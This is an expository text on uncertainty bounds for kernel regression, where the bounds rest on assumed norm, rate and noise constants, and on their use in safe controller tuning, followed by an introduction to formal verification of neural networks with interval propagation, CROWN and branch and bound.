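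Suppose the surveyor has a single reading, a height of 1 m at $x = 0$, and uses $\ell = 1$ km. The prediction $s(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$ has norm 1, and $P(x) = \sqrt{1 - e^{-x^2}}$. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 0.61 m and $P(1) = 0.795$. With $\Gamma = 2$ the error is at most $0.795 \times \sqrt{4 - 1} = 1.38$ m, so the ground there lies between −0.77 m and 1.98 m.

| Distance from the reading | Prediction | Largest error, $\Gamma = 2$ | Largest error, $\Gamma = 20$ |
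|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 km | 0.61 m | 1.38 m | 15.9 m |
| 5 km | 0.00 m | 1.73 m | 20.0 m |

Without any reading, the largest error would be $\Gamma$, 2 m or 20 m. At 5 km, the reading reduces this error only because the ground's height of 1 m at the start accounts for part of the norm that $\Gamma$ allows. Far from the data, the width of the interval therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed $\Gamma$.

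This lesson has an awkward exception. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, prove that with the squared-exponential kernel, $P(x)$ shrinks everywhere even if all the readings come from one small region. For $n$ exact readings anywhere on a stretch of length $D$, their result gives

$$P(x)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{n!}\left(\frac{2D^2}{\ell^2}\right)^{n} \quad \text{at every point of the stretch.}$$

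With $D = 5$ km, $n = 150$ and $\Gamma = 2$, a surveyor who took all 150 readings within the first metre of the track would get the height of the other five kilometres to within a third of a millimetre. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the height function is so smooth that any short piece determines the rest, which is not true of real ground.

Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. With these kernels, $P(x)$ can approach zero only if there are readings arbitrarily close to $x$. Another reason for their advice is that the squared-exponential kernel makes the weights very hard to compute. In one of their tests, eight evenly spaced readings were enough to exhaust the precision of standard computer arithmetic.

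### What noise adds

Now let each reading be off by up to $E$. A function that passes exactly through the readings would reproduce their errors, so Maddalena and colleagues use kernel ridge regression, which accepts a small misfit in return for a smaller norm. From here on, $s$ is this smoothed fit and $\hat s$ is the function that passes exactly through the noisy readings. In slightly condensed notation, their bound is

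$$|s(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; P(x)\sqrt{\Gamma^2 - m^2} \;+\; E \sum_i |w_i(x)| \;+\; |s(x) - \hat s(x)| .$$

The first term is the noise-free bound, but the norm in that bound depends on the exact readings, which are unknown. The term therefore uses $m$, the smallest norm of any function that passes within $E$ of every reading. The second term is the most that errors of size $E$ could shift $\hat s(x)$ if they all shifted it in the same direction. The last term is the gap between the smoothed fit and $\hat s$, which we can calculate.

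With $E = 0.2$ m and light smoothing, the surveyor's single reading gives terms of 1.46, 0.12 and 0.02 m at a distance of 1 km. The smoothed prediction there is 0.58 m, so the interval runs from −1.02 m to 2.19 m. The upper end is impossible, since ground of norm 2 never rises above 2 m. The interval is too wide because the formula adds three separate worst cases that no single function produces together.

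Noise also means that more data can widen the interval, which never happens with exact data. Suppose the surveyor takes a second reading 100 m beyond the first. To predict the height at 1 km, $\hat s$ extends the slope between the two points, with weights of −5.7 and 6.4. Errors of 20 cm in opposite directions change that slope so much that the second term rises from 0.12 m to 2.42 m. The interval is then wider than with no readings at all. The earlier interval is still valid, so one can keep the overlap of the old and new intervals, as Maddalena and colleagues point out. They also advise spreading the readings evenly and dropping some that lie too close together.

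They tested the effect of spacing on a function of two inputs with 625 readings and noise of up to 0.5. The average error bound was 2.10 with the readings on a grid and 3.60 with the readings at random positions. Adding 44 readings along the edges brought the second figure down to 2.66. (The function was a polynomial, so strictly speaking it was outside the kernel's space, and their $\Gamma$ of 196.1 was an estimate with a safety factor.)

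Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, get a narrower bound by using the weights of the smoothed fit. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the unknown function as a random draw and uses the kernel as its correlation. Its prediction is the same as that of kernel ridge regression, and it comes with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which equals $P(x)$ when there is no noise. Reed and colleagues use these formulas without assuming that $f$ is random. Their bound has two terms:

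$$|s(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\sqrt{\Gamma^2 - c} \;+\; E \sum_i |h_i(x)| .$$

Here $h_i(x)$ are the smoothed weights, and $c$ is a deduction for the complexity that the readings already require. For the surveyor's two readings, moderate smoothing changes the weights to −0.36 and 0.98 and reduces the noise term from 2.42 m to 0.27 m. However, the first term grows, because $\sigma(1) = 0.75$ while $P(1) = 0.48$. Without the deductions for the readings, the first two terms of the older bound total 3.4 m, and the new bound is 1.8 m.

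In experiments by Reed and colleagues, the gain over an earlier deterministic bound by Hashimoto and colleagues varied. For a linear system with two inputs, the average bound fell from 1.45 to 0.86, while the actual error was about 0.06. For a car model with five inputs, the average bound fell only from 11.7 to 10.33, while the actual error was 0.51, and a poorer choice of smoothing raised the bound to 13.0. A kernel that included a trained neural network gave much smaller bounds, such as 1.48 for the car. However, the norm limit must also hold for the learned kernel, and part of the evidence that it does was a check at 50,000 random points.

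### Finding the exact worst case

A computer can search for the single worst function instead of adding up separate worst cases. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) shows that this search is a convex optimisation problem, a type that standard software solves reliably. The result is the narrowest interval that the norm limit and the noise limit allow. For the surveyor's single noisy reading, the exact interval at 1 km is −0.97 m to 2.00 m. However, the problem grows with the number of readings, and the software has to solve it completely before the answer counts as a bound.

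Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, reduce the search to a single number. They limit the total noise energy, $\sum_i w_i^2 \le \Gamma_w^2$, where $w_i$ now stands for the error in reading $i$. Then they merge the two limits into one weaker condition:

$$\|f\|^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i w_i^2 \;\le\; \Gamma^2 + \frac{\Gamma_w^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

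Any function and errors that satisfy both original limits also satisfy the merged limit for any positive $\sigma$, so every $\sigma$ gives a valid bound. The best $\sigma$ gives the exact worst case. The merged problem has a closed-form solution that looks like the usual Gaussian process interval, with a prediction plus or minus a multiple of a standard deviation. In the surveyor's example, $\sigma = 0.2$ gives −1.03 m to 2.20 m. The lower end is tightest at about $\sigma = 0.3$ and the upper end at about $\sigma = 3$, and together they reproduce the exact interval. A search for the best $\sigma$ that stops early still returns a valid but wider bound.

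An energy limit is a weaker assumption than a limit on each error. If 100 readings are each off by at most 1 cm, their total energy is at most 100 cm², but that limit also allows one error of 10 cm and 99 perfect readings. The method of Scharnhorst and colleagues therefore gives narrower intervals when the individual limits are known.

Lahr and colleagues (2026) extend the one-number search to several numbers, which covers both kinds of noise limit and functions with several outputs. They test it on a simulated quadrotor in wind that can blow harder sideways than up or down. The table gives average results for 1,000 measurements, and a gap of 0 means the exact bound.

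| Method | Noise limit | Gap to the exact bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | depends on wind direction | 0.00 | 303 s |
| Search over $\sigma$, stopped after 100 steps | depends on wind direction | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | same in all directions | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Reed and colleagues | same in all directions | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

Part of the gap in the last two rows comes from the cruder noise limit, which those methods require. At these speeds, only the last method is fast enough for a controller that needs a new bound many times per second.

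### When errors may cancel

All these bounds let the errors conspire. If the errors are independent and average zero, large conspiracies are unlikely, and a probabilistic bound can take advantage of that. Suppose the surveyor takes $N$ readings at almost the same spot and averages them, with $E = 20$ cm. In the worst case the average is still off by 20 cm, however large $N$ is. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent bounded errors, puts the error of the average, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, below

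$$E\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} .$$

At 99% confidence, the probabilistic bound is 6.5 cm for 100 readings and 29 cm for five. It is tighter than the deterministic bound of 20 cm from 11 readings onwards. But averaging does not remove a constant error, like the one from the bent hook on the linen cart's tape, so with such an error the 6.5 cm bound could be wrong.

Lahr and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2025 experiments, over 1,000 runs with randomly generated functions and up to 1,000 readings. With few readings, their deterministic bound was much narrower than a standard 99% probabilistic bound. As readings increased, the deterministic bound stopped improving while the probabilistic one kept shrinking. In 2026, Lahr and colleagues pointed out that the deterministic bound still holds if one discards readings to save computing time, which is not true of the usual probabilistic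 bounds.

Reed and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the noise term of their bound. For the car model, this lowers the average bound from 10.33 to 5.60, at 95% confidence. The difference matters more in a safety calculation for a pendulum with random disturbances. With the deterministic bound, they could guarantee a probability of at least 92.3% that the pendulum stays in its safe region for one step. The guarantee drops by 7.7 percentage points with each further step, which leaves 23% after ten. With the probabilistic bound, the guarantee is 99.9% after ten steps, again at 95% confidence.

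In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) object that the probabilistic bound of Reed and colleagues does not hold at all inputs simultaneously. This matters for safety because the probability of a failure grows with the number of inputs. If a bound holds with probability 95% at each of 20 inputs, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Deterministic bounds avoid this problem because they have no failure probability to accumulate.

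Teutsch and colleagues nevertheless call deterministic bounds "overly conservative" and offer a probabilistic bound that does hold everywhere at once. It separates ignorance from noise:

$$|s(x) - f(x)| \;\le\; \Gamma\,\tilde\sigma(x) + \eta(x), \qquad \tilde\sigma(x)^2 = \sigma(x)^2 - \rho^2 \sum_i h_i(x)^2 ,$$

where $\rho$ sets the amount of smoothing. The usual standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ mixes the two sources of uncertainty, and the subtraction removes the part due to noise. What remains, $\Gamma\tilde\sigma(x)$, is a deterministic limit on the error that the fit would have with exact readings. Only $\eta(x)$ is probabilistic. To make it hold everywhere, they apply a probability inequality at the points of a fine grid and use the smoothness of the kernel to cover the gaps. The formula for $\eta$ depends on what is known about the noise, which may be correlated and need not have any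 finite limit.

The main experiments by Teutsch and colleagues compare the new bound with other probabilistic bounds, so they do not measure how conservative the deterministic ones are. At 99.9% confidence, the new bound was narrower than a widely used bound by Abbasi-Yadkori in every setting. An older bound by Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe was up to 7.5% narrower when there were few readings, but it got worse as readings accumulated. Teutsch and colleagues also tested a controller that acts only when the bound shows an action to be safe, and measured how often it could find such an action across the test states. The older bound did better at first, by less than 1.1%, but the new one later did better. When the noise had no upper limit, so that no deterministic bound was available, the controller eventually found a safe action in 71.6% of the states.

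All these bounds, deterministic or probabilistic, need a known limit on the function norm, and the stated probability covers only the noise. Suppose the surveyor assumes $\Gamma = 2$ but the ground has a norm of 5. After an exact reading of 1 m at the start, the height 1 km away could be 4.5 m, far above the upper bound of 1.98 m. If the surveyor repeated the survey with a very accurate instrument, a 99% bound could fail every time because the ground would not change.

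## Where the constants come from, and what happens when they are wrong

Every bound so far has relied on numbers that somebody supplied: a rate limit $L$ or a norm limit $\Gamma$ for the function, and a limit $E$ for the noise. We cannot rely on the readings alone to estimate these numbers, because we can use readings to show that a constant is too small but not that it is large enough.

### A spike between two readings

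Suppose engineers test the braking car at every half metre per second and never see the stopping distance grow by more than 3 m per m/s. Suppose also that the brake software has a fault between 12.2 and 12.3 m/s. The brakes respond late in that range, by up to half a second at 12.25 m/s, which adds about 6 m to the stopping distance. Every test result stays the same, but the stopping distance now climbs by about 120 m per m/s between 12.2 and 12.25 m/s.

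In general, a spike of height $h$ and width $w$ between two tested inputs has a slope of roughly $2h/w$, which we can make as large as we like without changing any reading. The readings are therefore compatible with every $L$ above some minimum. The same is true of the function norm, because a high enough value at one untested input pushes the norm above any $\Gamma$. The bent hook causes the same problem for the noise limit, because repeated readings do not reveal it.

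Spikes also cause errors in standard mathematical software. *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (2013) describes a spiky function with an area of about 0.3694 under its curve, for which a MATLAB routine returned 0 even with the error tolerance set to $10^{-14}$. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) builds such functions the same way as the adversary who answers every query with zero. Two of the three routines tested on these functions stopped after about a dozen points, and all three were off by 1. Any routine of this kind can give a wrong answer, so the 2013 paper objects only that users had no theory for determining which functions the routine could handle.

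What the readings do provide is a minimum,

$$\hat L = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{|y_i - y_j| - 2E}{\|x_i - x_j\|},$$

the steepest slope between any two readings after an allowance for noise. For the car's two original tests, this is the 1.575 m per m/s calculated earlier, which is below the true maximum of 2. Huang and colleagues study an estimator of this type, which picks the smallest constant consistent with the data, and show that it approaches the true constant as readings accumulate. At any finite stage it may still be too low.

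Estimating the constant statistically does not remove the problem. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every input, and constructs a lower confidence bound instead. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) shows that with at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ random samples, the chance that a fresh sample breaks the estimated limit is below $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$. Setting $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to 1% takes 461 samples, but the guarantee still allows violations of any size on fewer than 1% of samples.

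### Refuted, or not refuted yet

*Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) calls a limit on a system's disturbances "unfalsified" if some disturbances within the limit would make the model reproduce the recorded data exactly. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can disprove a scientific theory but never prove it.

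The optimistic method finds the smallest limit on the disturbances that is consistent with the data. More data can raise this limit but never lower it, because new readings can only rule out explanations, so any smaller limit is permanently ruled out. The pessimistic method finds a limit that covers all the disturbances that could have produced the data. This limit is finite only if the data and the model confine the possible disturbances to a bounded set, and with noisy measurements the argument also assumes a limit on the noise. In a simulation of a pendulum on a cart, the optimistic limit rose steadily with more data, while the pessimistic limit moved up and down but stayed above it. Even the pessimistic limit covers only disturbances during the recording, so a stronger push later could exceed it.

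Data also tend to refute combinations of constants rather than single ones. The car's two tests require $4L + 2E \ge 6.9$, which rules out assuming both $L = 1$ and $E = 0.3$. Raising $L$ alone to 1.575 or $E$ alone to 1.45 would resolve the contradiction, so the readings do not show which constant was wrong.

### What a wrong constant does

Fiedler and colleagues measured the harm done by wrong constants in their 2024 study of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine while trying to avoid unsafe settings. SafeOpt relies on an interval that extends a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ on either side of its prediction. The proven multiple is the norm limit plus a term for noise. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead, typically a fixed multiple of 2, 3 or 4.

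They first tested the interval alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each. Each data set had 100 readings at random inputs between 0 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. They then checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction at every input from −2 to 2. On average, the function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest value possible with that average, so the interval must have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for others. Part of the reason is probably that there were no readings below 0 or above 1. Far from the data, $\sigma(x)$ is about 1, so the interval covers only values between about −2 and 2, but a function of norm 10 can reach a height of 10.

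Next they ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average value, so that only some settings were safe. The table compares the rule of thumb with proven multiples based on different norm limits, and with LoSBO, which judges safety from $L$ and $E$ alone. "Performance" is how far the best setting found lies above the safety limit, as a share of what was possible.

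| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed multiple of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

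For the worst function, the rule of thumb led to 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The norm limit of 2.5 led to 1,338, although the algorithm was set to allow at most 100. The promised 1% applies to each function separately, which matters to an engineer with only one machine, so the norm limit's average of 0.86% across all functions does not show that the promise was kept.

In the LoSBO experiment, Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. They tried wrong kernels and length scales, which do not affect LoSBO's safety, but they report no test with an $L$ that was too low. The experiment therefore shows that LoSBO performs well with a correct $L$, but not how often engineers would have one.

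The table also shows why a very large constant does not solve the problem. Doubling the correct norm limit kept every run safe, but more than two thirds of the runs never started. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a norm limit five times too large, in which the algorithm could not certify any setting as safe and stopped immediately.

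Setting $L$ too high has the same effect on LoSBO. In the barrier test, the second test could be 1.9 m/s faster than the first with $L = 3$, but only 0.475 m/s faster with $L = 12$. If the testers choose speeds from a list in steps of 0.5 m/s, the search with $L = 12$ ends after one test.

### Can engineers know a function norm?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive a useful limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but these either require the exact function or give only lower bounds from finitely many values. One formula, which splits the function into waves and gives more weight to the short ones, helps show what the norm measures and why it is hard to guess. For the surveyor's kernel, with a length scale of 1 km, a long series of ripples 1 km apart has about 1,600 times the norm of equally high ripples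 2 km apart, but its steepest slope is only twice as great. A surveyor may well know how steep the ground gets, but probably not how much of its shape comes from each wavelength, so it is hard even to tell whether a guess is cautious.

A rate limit sometimes follows from physics. A car braking from speed $v$ at $a$ m/s² stops within $v^2/(2a)$ metres, and the slope of this formula with respect to $v$ is $v/a$. If the speed never exceeds 20 m/s and the brakes always achieve at least 6.7 m/s², then $L = 3$ is enough. Fiedler and colleagues leave practitioners to judge, case by case, whether they can rely on such a limit.

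Tokmak and colleagues reply that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm, and that the noise limit is usually unknown too. The spike argument supports them on estimation from data. But the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Fiedler and colleagues were comparing what engineers know beforehand. They reject estimation for safety-critical tuning because the readings it needs must already be safe.

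However, we may also know little about $L$ in advance when tuning a controller. Tokmak and colleagues mention a system that multiplies its deviation from the target by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With a factor of 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. The two factors differ by only 0.0002, so an $L$ that covers both outcomes would have to be about 100 million. Many controllers have such a boundary between stable and unstable settings, and safe tuning has to avoid it.

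### Estimating a norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues propose to over-estimate the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee. In slightly simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. Generate 1,000 random functions, each a weighted sum of at least 500 kernel bumps. Choose some of the weights so that the function fits the readings, and draw the others at random between −1 and 1.
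2. Calculate the norm of each function.
3. Discard the largest norms. A formula allows the method to discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 with the settings in the paper.
4. Use the largest remaining norm as the limit.

A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only raise the limit and is not used in the proof. The proof guarantees, with at least 99% confidence, that the limit exceeds the true norm with a probability of at least 90%. The 99% accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw of the 1,000 functions, and the 90% is calculated by treating the true function as one more draw.

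This last step is the main assumption. The proof requires the true norm and the random norms to be independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed and that nobody has access to the process that produced it, so their assumption amounts to a prior belief about which functions are likely. An earlier version of the method, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm.

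Before any readings, a sum of 500 bumps with these random weights typically has a norm of about 13. If the real function had a norm of 50, the estimate would probably be too low until there were enough readings to detect the extra complexity. Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on 200 functions and found 2 under-estimates, well within the allowed 10%. But these functions were also sums of random bumps, with norms between 1 and 10, so the test was favourable. They also tuned two parameters of a real pendulum in 30 trials, all safe. A bound that uses the estimated norm is probabilistic, even if the rest of its proof is deterministic.

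Members of both camps have since worked together. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, repeat that finite data generally give only an under-estimate of the norm, and then add an assumption that allows more. The smallest-norm function through the readings has a norm that rises towards the true value as the grid gets finer. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel's space requires, the remaining gap shrinks in a predictable way. One can therefore fit the curve

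$$\|s_h\|^2 \approx c - c'\,h^{\beta}$$

to a series of grids, where $s_h$ is the smallest-norm function and $h$ is the greatest distance from any input to the grid. The estimated norm is $\sqrt{c}$. A second version aims for an upper bound.

The results are accurate. For a sine wave with true norm 4.49880, the two versions gave 4.49859 and 4.49873. Both are slightly too low, although Wenzel and colleagues write that the second version never fell short in their tests. It did not fall short in the other 15 cases with a known norm. They call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" because the predictable shrinkage describes what happens as grids become ever finer, and any real grid is finite.

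The method also needs exact readings on a dense grid, and it must be safe to take them at any input. The tests used up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. A computer program can provide such readings, unlike a braking car. One example is a chemical reactor controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, which engineers want to replace with a faster approximation. The estimated norm gave an error bound that held at all 10,000 points where Wenzel and colleagues checked it.

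### What would show each constant wrong

A constant is easier to trust if a feasible test could show that it is wrong before an accident does. The sources differ a good deal in this respect.

| Source | Example for the car | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | braking of at least 6.7 m/s per second gives $L = 3$ | a measured deceleration below 6.7, or a delay that the formula leaves out |
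| Simulation | steepest slope in simulated stops, plus a margin | a real stop that differs too much from the simulated one |
| Estimation from readings | steepest slope between tests, times a safety factor | a steeper slope in later tests; the existing ones cannot |
| Random functions that fit | norm limit from 1,000 random functions | a reading outside the resulting bounds; one car cannot test the assumed distribution |
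| Expert judgement | "I have never seen more than 3" | a steeper slope in any test, or a poor record on similar cars |

Physics has the advantage that engineers can test its premises separately. For example, they can measure deceleration on an empty track. But the formula $v/a$ also assumes that braking starts at once, so measuring only deceleration would miss the software fault at 12.25 m/s.

A simulation can cover many more conditions than a test track, but it has to be checked against reality, and the checks cover only some of those conditions. *Intrinsic Uncertainties in Modeling Complex Systems* (2014), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, finds that an unknown effect can be small wherever a model has been checked and still have no meaningful limit elsewhere, unless there are further constraints. A simulation that matches every braking test on a dry road may therefore be badly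 wrong on ice.

In practice, engineers combine sources to set the constants. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes tuning a controller on an Opel Astra, with rate limits from expert knowledge and simulation. The team used limits of 4 and 1.5 to tune one parameter, and raised the first limit to 10 to tune three. The reported run had no safety violations and improved performance by about 28%. During the experiments, however, faults in the communication protocol fed false measurements into the optimisation. The sensor's noise limit does not cover these errors because the sensor did not produce them, and the team recovered the false values from the log files only after the experiment.

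## Bounding what a trained neural network can output

A bound on a trained neural network's output can be proved using only the network's formula, without the constants that error bounds require and that measurements alone cannot justify.

Verifying a neural network $s$ means proving that $s(x)$ lies in a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs for every input $x$ in a set $X$, or finding an exception. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) frames this as a search for an input in $X$ that produces an unsafe output. Finding one such input, called a counterexample, shows that the network can produce an unsafe output on $X$. If the search finds none, a proof covering all of $X$ is still needed to show that every output is acceptable.

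Researchers have mostly studied the case where $X$ is a small box around one example. Take a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier turns them into one score per class and answers with the highest. The box contains every image whose values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the photograph's, where $\varepsilon$ is often 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. If the classifier assigns the photograph $x^*$ to class $c$, the property to prove is

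$$s_c(x) - s_j(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j \text{ and every } x \text{ with } |x_i - x^*_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

This property is called local robustness. Testing cannot establish it, because the box holds more than $10^{1465}$ images even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound, so the difficulty is in proving properties while remaining sound.

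### Following intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that requires the least computation. It replaces every number in the network with a range. Many networks alternate weighted sums with the function $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Both steps are easy to carry out on ranges. To add two ranges, we add their lower ends and their upper ends. Multiplying a range by a negative weight swaps its ends, and relu raises any negative end to zero.

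Consider the network

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | Interval method | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| $\text{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $\text{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| the sum | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

Every line except the last is exact. The sum can't reach 2, because both terms would have to be 1, and one needs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ while the other needs the reverse. The intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same inputs.

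Splitting the problem into two cases recovers it. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second term is zero and the first is $x_1 - x_2$, which lies between 0 and 1. If $x_1 \le x_2$, the terms swap roles and the range is the same. Together the cases cover all inputs, so the output lies between 0 and 1. (The network computes $|x_1 - x_2|$.)

The interval result of 0 to 2 is valid but conservative. It would prove that the output never exceeds 3. The output also never exceeds 1.5, but the interval is too wide to prove this, so the verifier would have to return "unknown". In a deep network, each layer's bounds are computed from the overestimates of the layer before, so the overestimation tends to grow.

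### Straight lines in place of relu

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It carries linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. The obstacle is the kink in relu, so CROWN encloses the function between two straight lines. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \quad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

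The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the kink. If $z$ cannot change sign, relu is either 0 throughout or $z$ throughout, so no enclosure is needed. The neuron (a weighted sum followed by relu) is then called stable.

In the example, the difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ runs from −1 to 1. The upper line is $(z + 1)/2$ for the first term and $(-z + 1)/2$ for the second. The $z$ parts cancel when the lines are added, leaving 1, so CROWN finds the true maximum without splitting anything.

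For a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each relu in the last layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, and repeats this layer by layer until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone. To maximize this formula over a box, we set each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger. The bounds $l$ and $u$ on the hidden neurons come from applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

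The lines also lose information, as another small network shows:

$$r(z) = \text{relu}(z) - \text{relu}(z - 0.5), \quad z \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Its output is 0 up to $z = 0$, rises to 0.5, and then stays there. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. CROWN uses the upper line $(z + 1)/2$ for the first term and the lower line $\alpha(z - 0.5)$ for the second. Its bound is also 1 when $\alpha = 0$, but falls to 0.75 when $\alpha = 0.5$, the lowest value any $\alpha$ gives.

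Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a good one and stop at any time. The "α" in α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026, refers to this search. But no choice of $\alpha$ can prove that the output of $r$ stays below 0.6.

### Branch and bound

Splitting at $z = 0$ closes the gap. For $z \le 0$, both terms of $r$ are zero. For $z \ge 0$, the first term is exactly $z$, and the lower line with $\alpha = 1$ shows that the output is at most $z - (z - 0.5) = 0.5$.

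Branch and bound does this systematically. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes a bound for each. If the bound proves the property for a case, the verifier drops that case. Otherwise it splits the case into smaller ones, either by halving a range of inputs or by considering separately whether some neuron's sum is positive or negative. It also looks for counterexamples. If the property were "the output of $r$ stays below 0.4", trying $z = 0.7$ would refute it. With relu neurons the process has to end, because once every neuron's sign is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check exactly.

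A deliberately simple competition entry, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN, with and without tuned slopes, but never splits. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties and α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

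The drawback of splitting is the number of cases it can create. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so in principle there are $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of signs. A better algorithm probably cannot avoid this exponential growth in general, because exact verification of relu networks is NP-complete. Szász and colleagues credit this result to the 2017 *Reluplex* paper.

The reason is that a relu network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose we have a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then $\text{relu}(b - a - c)$ is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Build one such neuron for each condition and let the first output be

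$$y_1 = 1 - (\text{sum of these neurons}),$$

which reaches 1 only if every condition holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule those out. For each input $x$, the expression $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(2x - 1)$ is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. Let $y_2$ be the sum of these expressions. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$.

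A verifier that answered every such question quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does. NP-complete also means that verification is no harder than these puzzles. If an unsafe input exists, someone who is told the sign of each neuron can confirm this quickly by solving linear equations and inequalities.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are much easier. The competition includes 100 networks built from random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each, and the leading tools solved all of them in both years. They also settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, whereas the original verification runs took up to several days and left some questions open. Most of the $10^{90}$ combinations never need to be checked individually, because a neuron that is stable throughout the input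 box needs no splitting, and a good bound rules out many combinations at once. Difficulty depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons. One benchmark, Relusplitter, makes problems harder just by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes.

### What current verifiers can solve

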